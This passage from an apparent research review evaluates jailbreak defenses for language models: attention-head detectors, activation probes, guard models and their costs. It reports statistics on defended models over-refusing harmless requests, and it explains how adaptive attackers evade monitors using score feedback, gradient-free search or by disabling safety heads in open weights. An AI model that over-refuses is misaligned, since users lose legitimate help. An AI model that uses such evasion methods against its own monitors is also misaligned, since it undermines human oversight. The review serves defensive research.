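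Even the narrow win on Llama-3-8B came mainly from ToxicChat, the set of real conversations, where the detector scored 0.804 and WildGuard 0.707. WildGuard did better on all three datasets of adversarial prompts:

| Dataset | Detector on Llama-3-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial version | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| SALAD-Bench | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.943 | 0.978 |

WildGuard, which reads only the text, detected the attacks in these datasets better, even though a harm signal that survives jailbreaks should help most there. WildGuard may have had an advantage on WildJailbreak because some of the same researchers created both.

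The detector compares better with methods that also need no training. On Qwen-7B, the only model in this comparison, it beat Gradient Cuff on all ten datasets and CAST on nine. It lost to CAST on WildJailbreak, 0.923 to 0.945.

A probe trained on the residual stream can do much better than a guard model on the task the probe was built for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. At every token, the probe reads the residual stream and updates a running summary of the session. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the same validation data. In long sessions with AI agents, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, prompted to act as a classifier, caught 72.7%.

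On isolated requests, however, three prompted language models outperformed the probe, scoring between 0.877 and 0.893 against its 0.867 on a measure that covers only false-alarm rates below 10%. The probe had trained on more than a million labeled passages, while the language models had only a written policy. The same procedure labeled the training and test data, so the probe could also learn patterns specific to that procedure. The probe's large lead on agent sessions therefore reflects specialized training as well as access to activations.

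In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the value of access to a model's original activations. Their monitors predicted whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's answer. Some used activations from the original run, while others of the same design used activations from the same model as it reprocessed the transcript with a paraphrased input, different formatting or an added system prompt. Monitors with the original activations did best in every setting, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC.

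Most of the useful information was therefore available from a second reading of the transcript. The tasks didn't include jailbreak detection, and every monitor used the same model that had produced the answer, so a different guard model might do worse. Still, the result suggests that the main benefit of monitoring the original activations may be avoiding a second run.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

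A fair comparison would have every monitor protect the same model and read the same text, ending at the same point. A monitor that also reads the reply has more evidence than one that reads only the prompt. Accuracy can also depend on which token positions a monitor uses. When Zheng and colleagues averaged activations over the whole prompt instead of using only the last token's, accuracy on their main benchmark fell from 95.38% to 67.11%.

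The monitors would also need the same labeled examples, including those used to choose heads or layers, because choosing the best few of 1,024 heads is a form of training. The guard model would need fine-tuning on these examples instead of only a prompt.

A fair comparison of heads and layers would need the same kind of classifier for both, with a similar number of inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained many probes on the same middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe that averaged over tokens had a test error of 6.18%, while a more elaborate probe had 2.64%, on a measure that gives extra weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. If a comparison gave heads the better classifier, they could look superior to layers only because of that classifier.

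Finally, the researchers would set every threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless text, and test on datasets not used in training. They would mainly compare selected heads, an equal number of random heads, one layer, all layers, and the guard model.

### Probes in deployed systems

The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described in detail read whole layers. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, prefer a design with ten "attention heads". These are small learned parts of the probe that set how much each token counts, and are separate from Gemini's own heads.

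*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic trained on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector per token. Anthropic tested it on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and using fewer layers consistently gave worse results. This counts against reading only a small part of the model, although reading a few heads spread over many layers might lose less than reading a few whole layers.

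The same test is the fairest of these comparisons between a probe and a guard model, because Cunningham and colleagues trained the monitors on similar data and set each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did almost as well as a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a guard about a third that size.

Combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two guards. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku guard's scores than the two guards' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku guard miss different attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which somewhat inflates the combinations' measured performance, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku guard.

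Kramár and colleagues found similar differences. Their preferred probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 8.74%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%.

Because probes take so little computation, developers can run them on everything and use a guard model only for suspicious or uncertain cases. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a guard with 4 billion parameters. In their final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the Haiku guard during a month-long trial. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a guard on every exchange. Google's version sent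 about 8% of prompts to Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash alone. Its measured error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

OpenAI uses a similar sequence to monitor its own research systems. According to SecurityWeek, activation classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anomalies to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. This description fits probes on either heads or layers.

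Layer probes already do the initial screening with almost no compute. A detector built on selected heads could do it too, but switching would make sense only if it caught more attacks or gave operators more useful explanations.

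## Do the defenses hold against attackers who know them?

Most results so far come from running a stored set of jailbreak prompts, not designed to beat the defense, through the defended model and counting how many still work. An adaptive attacker instead keeps revising prompts based on how the defended system responds. The two tests can give opposite results. MetaSecAlign, a defense that trains models to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the stored attacks in AgentDojo. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks against the defended model, 96% succeeded.

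Stored jailbreaks are an especially weak test of a monitor because their creators wanted a model to comply and had no reason to evade a detector. In Yin and colleagues' data, the jailbreak text strengthened the safety-aligned heads. Someone trying to evade a monitor would avoid such text, and tests on stored prompts can't show how much of the signal would remain.

### What attackers can see

An attacker with white-box access to both the model and the defense can compute every head's output on any prompt, as well as gradients for the detector's score and the model's reply.

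Other attackers see only the detector's score. They can't calculate gradients, but they can tell whether each change to a prompt helped. Nasr and colleagues used this feedback to guide their search for attacks on four stand-alone detectors of prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked so ordinary that a detector couldn't have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless prompts.

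An attacker who sees only replies learns much less. The attacker can still tell from a blocked reply that the attempt failed. If the blocking message differs from the model's usual refusals, the attacker can also tell which safeguard stopped the attempt, so a provider has a reason to make the messages look the same. Defenses that change the model itself, such as Attention Sharpening and Attention Head-level Dropout, have no separate score to reveal.

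An attacker can know how a defense works without having access to it. For example, they may have read the paper behind a detector but not know which heads a provider chose. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By their standard, a defense isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

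### The tests these defenses have passed

The main defenses built on attention have faced tests of very different strength:

| Defense | Attacks in the test | Did anyone create the attacks against the defended system? |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' detector | Stored jailbreaks from public datasets | No |
| Zheng and colleagues' detector | Two existing sets of altered images | No |
| Attention Head-level Dropout | Published attacks with their original settings | Probably, but without redesigning them |
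| Attention Sharpening | GCG, run on the sharpened model | Yes, with the standard version of the attack |

Yin and colleagues describe their detector as having "strong adversarial robustness", based on its accuracy on SALAD-Bench, WildJailbreak and the adversarial version of HarmBench. The prompts in these datasets are fixed, so the result shows that the detector recognizes many known jailbreaks but doesn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. An adaptive attacker would have to lower an average over dozens or hundreds of components, but one change to a prompt might lower many of their scores together, because every score is a projection onto the same refusal direction.

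Zheng and colleagues' detector stopped most of the attacks that used altered images, including those in a set it hadn't trained on. This is a good result against attackers who don't know about the detector, but it is little evidence that the detector would stop those who do. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier work on image recognition, an attacker could fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

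Huang and colleagues tested Dropout against the random-search attack "Adaptive", using its published code and original settings. They don't state whether they repeated the search on the retrained models or reused prompts that had worked on the original ones. They probably repeated it, because the code needs a target model to guide the search. If so, the attack responded to the defended model, but nobody changed its strategy to exploit how Dropout works. Its near-total failure is therefore stronger evidence than the failure of stored prompts would be, but weaker than the failure of an attack designed to break Dropout.

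Attention Sharpening faced the most direct test. Hu and colleagues ran GCG on the sharpened models with the same settings as in their earlier experiments. The average attack success rate across four models was 0.42 without the defense, 0.34 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.23 at a temperature of 0.2. The improvement differed greatly between models:

| Model | No defense (*T* = 1) | *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
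| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, averaged | about 0.47 | about 0.36 |
| All four, averaged | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The figures for Mistral and Gemma follow from the other rows. Hu and colleagues describe the attack's success rate on Gemma as low at every temperature, so most of the 0.36 must come from Mistral, where the attack probably still worked more than half the time at the strongest setting. Llama was already resistant, so most of the evidence that sharpening helps comes from Qwen.

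Qwen's improvement could also have another cause. GCG uses gradients to choose which changes to try, and sharpening can make those gradients nearly vanish. For a head that attends to two tokens, the sensitivity of the leading token's weight *A* to its score *s* is

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s} = \frac{A(1-A)}{T}$$

If the two scores differ by 2, *A* is 0.88 at *T* = 1 and the sensitivity is 0.105. At *T* = 0.2, *A* is 0.99995 and the sensitivity is about 0.0002, more than 400 times smaller. Gradients would then give GCG little guidance, even if a suffix that defeats the defense exists. Sharpening has the opposite effect when the two scores are nearly equal, so its overall effect on GCG is uncertain. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help show whether sharpening removes jailbreaks or only makes them harder for GCG to find.

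### Adaptive attacks on related defenses

None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked reads or changes selected attention heads. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model's internal response to harmful requests. They attacked it using a second language model that learned from its own failed attempts, and succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. A defense isn't safer just because it acts inside the model, though this result doesn't show that Dropout would fail too.

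By December 2024, researchers had produced inputs that evade activation monitors, and *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes the monitors' robustness in real use as unclear. In May 2026, Srivastava and Panda reported that attacks aimed at attention succeeded on two of three models and failed on the third, whose safety attention was the most spread out. This fits the argument for spreading refusal over more heads, but the three models differ in many other ways.

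*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe against attackers who knew about it. The probe reads a layer's activations as the model begins its reply. On a Llama model, it caught every attack of two kinds, but only 65% of attacks when the attacker chose prompts for their low probe scores. Of those attacks, 30% succeeded. The search considered only 21 candidates at a time, and a larger search might find stronger attacks. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

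In the same experiments, the Llama probe stopped every attempt at another kind of attack, but it also stopped every harmless reply in the same format. It was reacting to the format, so it would have been useless in practice. Tests with adaptive attacks therefore need to include harmless examples that resemble the attacks, or a defense like this one can look successful.

### Can defenders retrain their monitors?

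A monitor doesn't have to be perfect when it is first deployed. Zheng and colleagues' detector is a logistic regression, so a provider could retrain it quickly whenever someone finds a way around it. The provider can also look for weaknesses before attackers do. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* presents a way to do this with an ordinary language model and no extra training.

However, training on known attacks has a poor record. Nasr and colleagues tested three defenses that had learned from earlier attacks and broke all of them. They conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalize, as researchers had already found with image classifiers. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did help image classifiers, but only against the types of attack used. A provider could train a head-based detector this way, but retraining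 it occasionally on reported evasions would be closer to training on a fixed collection.

Probes can fail even without a deliberate attack when inputs differ from their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones. Once a provider knows about this problem, it can add long texts to the training data. Evasions are harder to add because the monitor didn't flag them, so the provider needs another way to find them, such as a guard model, user reports or checks on random samples of traffic.

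Retraining the language model to lower its probe scores carries a different risk, which is that the model might learn to hide the signal while still producing harmful answers. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* cites evidence that models can learn to evade certain monitors during fine-tuning. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, but they consider it an open question whether probes are robust to models that try to evade monitoring, particularly when the scores are used in training.

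### Do secrecy and rate limits help?

In Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON, keeping the defense secret stopped some attacks, but far too few to rely on. MELON detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different task, which the attacker isn't supposed to know. A search without any knowledge of the defense succeeded 76% of the time because it found working attacks by chance. With full knowledge, the success rate was 95%.

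Hiding the detector's score from attackers may help more than hiding its design. In the Llama tests in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, only the attack that used the probe's score evaded the probe. On Mistral, however, the other attacks evaded it too.

Rate limits work against attacks that need many attempts on the hosted model. GCG needs gradients, so an attacker would normally run it on a downloaded model and then try the finished suffix on the hosted one. The limit would apply only to those final attempts. If it applied to the whole search, which typically makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, finding one short suffix would take more than eight months at 1,000 prompts a day.

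Closing accounts can help more than slowing them down. The Llama probe caught 65% of attacks and let 30% succeed. If attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. If the provider closed the account at the first flag, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then would be 0.30/(0.30 + 0.65), or 32%. The attacker could still open another account. The provider would also close some innocent users' accounts, so a real policy would probably require several flags.

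Human attackers are harder to defend against than automated searches because they need fewer attempts and less feedback. More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' attack competition, with only limited information about the target systems. Collectively, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

FAR.AI estimated high costs for jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a hosted system can make attacks expensive. The estimates cover each system's safeguards as a whole, so they don't measure how much of the cost comes from secrecy, account limits or activation monitors.

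### Does evading a monitor weaken the answer?

Defenders argue that if a model can't answer a harmful request well without representing the harm, a prompt that hides the harm from the monitor might also hide it from the model, and the attacker would get a vague or irrelevant reply. This argument would hold even against an attacker who knew everything about the monitor.

Most of the available evidence suggests that they don't. On Llama, the probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* missed 35% of the prompts chosen for low scores, and 30% of all the prompts chosen this way succeeded, so about six in seven of those that evaded the probe still worked. The success rate doesn't measure how useful the answers were, so evasion may have made them less useful without making them harmless.

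Nasr and colleagues measured output quality when they attacked Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether outside text has diverted a model from its task. The attacker had to evade the detector and make the model do a different task, such as classifying spam instead of judging the sentiment of a text. Accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80%, about the same as without a defense. These tasks are simple and harmless, so the result may not apply to detailed instructions for something dangerous, where a small loss of precision could matter more.

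### Why open weights change the problem

Someone who runs a private copy of a model can remove changes to attention as easily as they can remove an external monitor. They can set the attention temperature back to 1 or skip the step in which DETAM boosts attention to the request. SafetyLock's correction is part of the model's parameters, but they can change those too.

Defenses built in through training are harder to remove because they have no separate part to delete. The owner can still fine-tune the model or alter a few heads, as Yin and colleagues did to defeat refusal in Llama-3-8B. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, switching off 64 heads raised the success rate of an image attack from 65.1% to 93.4%, while the model's score on a test of general ability fell only from 30.8 to 29.3. Dropout may make removing a few heads less effective, but fine-tuning could still weaken the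 backups that dropout creates.

The case for all these defenses therefore rests mainly on hosted models, where users can't change the weights.

When a company hosts an open-weight model, its users can't remove the defense from the company's servers, but an attacker can download the same model, rebuild a published detector and practice on the copy. The company never sees those attempts, so it can't limit or flag them. It could keep its choice of heads and its training data private, but an attacker who repeats the published selection method may find many of the same heads. A provider that keeps its weights secret has an advantage because attackers can't download its model to practice on.

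### What a decisive test would involve

Researchers would install several defenses on the same model, including a head-based detector, a layer probe and Attention Sharpening, and keep an undefended version for comparison. The detectors would need matched false-alarm rates, including on harmless prompts written in the style of the attacks. Separate teams would then attack each version with access to the weights, only the detector's score, or only the replies. Every team would know how the defense works and have the same budget.

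The attackers would need to write new prompts against each defended system and be free to change their methods. At least one automated attack should work without gradients, since a defense can seem secure just because its gradients don't help guide the attack. Skilled people should also attack the systems, since they found attacks that automated searches missed.

An attack should count as a success only if it gets past the whole system and produces a useful harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled, and researchers would need to do the same here. They would also compare each answer with one from the undefended model to test whether evading the defense makes the answer less useful, and record how success rises with the number of attempts and the money spent.

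After the first round, the defenders would retrain their systems on the successful attacks, and new teams would try again. Retraining would be a credible answer to evasion only if each new version took more effort to break than the last.

No such test can prove that a defense is secure, since a better attacker may come along, but it could still show whether these defenses are worth using. A head-based monitor would be worth using if it made useful jailbreaks much harder to produce than a layer probe did, for attackers who see only replies. If it failed against those attackers, success on stored jailbreaks would be a poor reason to deploy it, except as a lightweight filter for people who copy old prompts.

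## What the defenses cost in benign helpfulness

Most chatbot users ask for harmless things, so a defense's side effects mainly affect people it isn't meant to stop. A defended model may refuse their requests, give them worse answers, or use more time and computing power. Each of these effects needs its own test. For example, Park and colleagues found that ASGuard left Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test unchanged but more than doubled its refusals of harmless prompts that sound risky.

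### Refusals of harmless requests

Three teams whose defenses change the model itself used the same test, OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse. The refusal rates were:

| Defense | Model | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Head-level Dropout | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Attention Head-level Dropout | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.6% | 60.2% |
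| Attention Head-level Dropout | Qwen-7B-Chat | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Attention Head-level Dropout | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| DETAM | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| ASGuard | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| ASGuard | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| ASGuard | Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| ASGuard | OLMo-2-7B | 43.5% | 69.2% |

The same undefended Llama-2 model refused 79.1% of prompts in one study and 92.3% in another, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between studies.

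Dropout has the best results. None of the four models' refusal rates changed by more than 2.5 percentage points, and three fell slightly. Huang and colleagues argue that the models' greater resistance to jailbreaks therefore doesn't come from refusing more requests of every kind, and the figures support this, at least for this sort of prompt. But dropout doesn't fix over-refusal, and Llama-2 still refuses four in five of these harmless prompts.

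DETAM's result on OR-Bench-Hard is misleading on its own because the undefended model already refused almost every prompt, leaving little room for an increase. Li and colleagues also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts designed to provoke false refusals. The refusal rate there doubled, from 32.0% with no defense to 66.4% with DETAM. Li and colleagues describe DETAM as better at preserving usefulness because two rival defenses each refused about 78% of the prompts.

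ASGuard raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard the most. It minimizes over-refusal, as Park and colleagues describe it, only in comparison with some alternatives. Fine-tuning on data that contained 30% refusals produced even higher rates, from 80.3% on Llama to 98.5% on Qwen. Some gentler methods hardly increased refusals but gave less protection. RepBend, for example, cut the past-tense attack's success rate on Qwen from 51% to 30% while refusals of harmless prompts stayed at about 12%. ASGuard cut attack success to 8% but raised refusals by 58 percentage points, a large increase for a repair aimed at one kind of jailbreak.

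The source of the extra refusals differs between models. On Llama, the learned factors alone raised the refusal rate to 66.2%, and the later fine-tuning added almost nothing. On Qwen, the factors raised it to 42.6%, and fine-tuning added another 28 points. A developer who wants to reduce these refusals would have to adjust a different step for each model.

### False alarms from detectors

On the same hard but harmless prompts, the detector that Yin and colleagues built for Llama-3-8B cleared 41.8% and flagged the rest. The undefended model answered 32.9%. Of the two other detectors that need no training, CAST cleared 29.0% and Gradient Cuff 5.3%.

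Adding the detector does not make the model more permissive, because a user gets an answer only if the detector clears the prompt and the model then answers it. The combined system therefore can't answer more than the 32.9% that the model answers alone. If the detector and the model made their mistakes independently, it would answer only about 14% (0.418 × 0.329). To benefit from the detector's greater accuracy, a developer would have to make the model less cautious and rely on the detector to catch harmful requests.

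Zheng and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of harmless requests that the model answers, for models that accept images. On their main benchmark, it changed as follows:

| Model | No defense | Their detector | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.94% | 90.03% | 66.85% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 93.39% | 91.62% | 56.96% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 97.14% | 96.49% | 36.73% |

AdaShield adds a defensive instruction to prompts without separately judging whether each one is harmful, which may explain why it blocks so many harmless requests. The detector blocks far fewer of them, although on LLaVA it nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that went unanswered, from 5.1% to 10.0%. On VLGuard, the second dataset, pass rates stayed within about one point of the undefended models' rates.

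To limit over-refusal, the researchers have the model start again with a warning instead of refusing flagged prompts outright. In principle, the model could still answer a harmless request, but the warning leaves it little freedom to do so because it says to "refuse to respond immediately". A milder warning that told the model to check whether the request was harmful would correct more false alarms, but it might also let more attacks through.

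The system also adds a message to prompts that the detector clears, describing the input as "verified as safe" and asking for a thorough answer. This may help the pass rate by making the model less hesitant. It also makes the detector's misses more dangerous, because the message then labels a harmful request as safe.

### Worse answers to ordinary requests

A defense that changes attention can lower the quality of an answer without causing a refusal. Hu and colleagues tested Attention Sharpening on the 805 ordinary prompts of AlpacaEval. For each prompt, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins:

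| Model | No defense | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.50 | 78.14 | 79.13 | 62.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.13 | 75.96 | 80.50 | 62.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.83 | 84.35 | 84.60 | 67.08 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.14 | 84.41 | 87.39 | 71.68 |
| Average | 83.15 | 80.72 | 82.91 | 66.06 |

Sharpening lowered every model's win rate, by an average of 2.4 points, far less than SmoothLLM's 17 points. But Token Highlighter kept more of the original quality and blocked slightly more jailbreaks on average, so the main argument for sharpening is that it needs less computation.

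The loss grows as the temperature falls. Hu and colleagues chose a temperature for each model that balanced safety against quality. Their best results against newly optimized GCG attacks came at a temperature of 0.2, one of the low settings where they report a lower win rate. The average loss of 2.4 points may therefore understate the loss at that level of protection.

DETAM changes attention only for the first few output tokens, but it still made Llama-2 worse at ordinary instruction following. Li and colleagues found that the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction fell from 29.4% to 26.6% under a strict check and from 39.0% to 33.8% under a looser one. They acknowledge that changing more heads does more damage, especially in models without safety training, such as Vicuna-13B.

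Dropout training had small and mixed effects on benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Of the 28 scores, 18 fell, nine rose and one didn't change, and the average score fell by about 0.35 points. Llama-2 had both the largest fall, from 44.2 to 41.7 on science questions, and the largest rise, from 1.2 to 4.3 on programming. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise, but a slight overall decline is plausible. The researchers can't tell whether any decline came from dropout or from harmless training data that was too narrow, since all of it came from Alpaca. Training on the same data without dropout would separate the two.

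With ASGuard, all four models stayed within 0.2 points of their original scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The final fine-tuning step was important because the learned factors alone had cut Gemma's score from 72.2 to 50.3. These results are good evidence that the finished models keep their knowledge, but MMLU can't detect the large increase in refusals because exam questions rarely sound dangerous.

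A detector that acts only on the prompts it flags shouldn't affect answers to the rest. Zheng and colleagues tested their full system on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. The total score rose from 31.7 to 32.2 for LLaVA, fell from 26.3 to 25.3 for MiniGPT4 and stayed at 47.9 for Qwen-VL. Total scores on a second benchmark, MME, also changed little, but some subscores changed a lot. LLaVA's fell from 121 to 92 for commonsense reasoning and rose from 123 to 153 for judging positions.

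Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers always had the model output the most probable token. The likely cause is the message that the system adds to every prompt. An operator could avoid the problem by leaving the message off prompts that the detector clears.

SafetyLock applies its correction to every prompt, including harmless ones. The effect on ordinary answers depends on how strong the developer makes the correction.

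### Time and computing power

Detectors and Attention Sharpening need little extra computation, whereas SmoothLLM runs the model 20 times for each prompt. According to Hu and colleagues, Token Highlighter adds only one forward and one backward pass but roughly doubles the memory required. For a provider that serves many users from the same hardware, the extra memory may be a bigger problem than the extra time.

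Published speed comparisons can exaggerate a detector's advantage. Zheng and colleagues report that their defended system ran faster than the undefended model, but they measured this on a safety benchmark with many harmful prompts, where the defended model often replied with one short sentence instead of a long harmful answer. This saving would almost disappear on mostly harmless traffic, and the system would also have to process each prompt twice, first for the detector and then with the added message.

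DETAM takes about twice as long as the undefended model because it first has to find the user's intention. To avoid this, Li and colleagues suggest having the target model state the intention at the start of its reply, which would need only one run. Dropout, ASGuard and SafetyLock don't slow the finished model.

### Why a small false-alarm rate can be too high

Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that its detector catches 96% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false-alarm rates:

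| | 5% of harmless prompts flagged | 0.1% of harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 960 | 960 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of flagged prompts that are harmful | 1.9% | 49% |
| The same share in a test with equal numbers of each | 95% | 99.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 50,910 prompts, 98% of which are harmless. These rates are realistic for a published detector. On LLaVA, Zheng and colleagues' system blocked 96.4% of attacks and lowered the pass rate on harmless requests by 4.9 points. The harmless test questions had the same format as the attacks, so the system might raise fewer false alarms on everyday traffic.

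Balanced test sets hide the problem because they contain far too few harmless prompts. In a test with 1,000 prompts of each kind, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 50 false alarms, and 95% of the flagged prompts are harmful. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises macro-F1 only from 0.955 to 0.979, although it would spare nearly 49,000 users a false alarm in the example. Yin and colleagues describe all ten of their main datasets as balanced and report macro-F1 for each, so those scores are a poor guide to how often the detector would interrupt ordinary users.

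Balanced data can also lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. Yin and colleagues set theirs to maximize the F1 score on a validation set. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 80% of harmful prompts and flag 0.1% of harmless ones. On a balanced set, its F1 score would be 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the threshold that catches 96% and flags 5%, so maximizing F1 would select the looser threshold. Many providers would prefer the stricter one because, on the million prompts, it would avoid 48,951 false alarms while missing another 160 harmful prompts.

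The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does with the flagged prompt. If it refuses every flagged prompt, a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a general chatbot. If it sends flagged prompts to a guard model, as Anthropic and Google do, most false alarms only add some computation. A guard that cleared 98% of the 49,950 wrongly flagged prompts would leave 999, the same number as a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A detector that takes little compute is therefore useful as a first filter, even if it raises too many false alarms to justify refusals on its own.

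### Uses that the tests leave out

Tests of harmless use consist mainly of single questions, but many people now hold long conversations or leave an agent working for hours. If a detector checks every message, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the conversation. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 2%, but an agent that takes 500 steps would still have a 39% chance. In practice, errors would cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects, so they would affect fewer people but interrupt them repeatedly.

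These tests of ordinary helpfulness also don't cover reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Attention Sharpening alters how the model reads the prompt at every output token, so a small distortion could have many more chances to cause an error in a chain of several thousand tokens than in the short answers used to measure win rates.

The most serious gap in testing concerns people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. A security engineer may need to know how an exploit works in order to fix it, and a nurse may ask what dose of a drug is lethal. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard use prompts that only appear harmful, such as questions containing an alarming word. Professional requests are harder to judge because the same information could help an attacker.

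Some safety benchmarks treat such requests as attacks. The main dataset that Zheng and colleagues used labels health consultation, legal opinions and financial advice as harmful, and these categories make up about a quarter of its harmful test prompts. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell the categories apart, health consultation was among the easiest to recognize, and on LLaVA the classifier found every example. A detector trained on these labels scores higher when it blocks questions that many users would consider reasonable. To measure how much helpfulness is lost, researchers would need to collect requests from people in these professions, have specialists decide which deserve an answer, and compare the replies with and without the defense.
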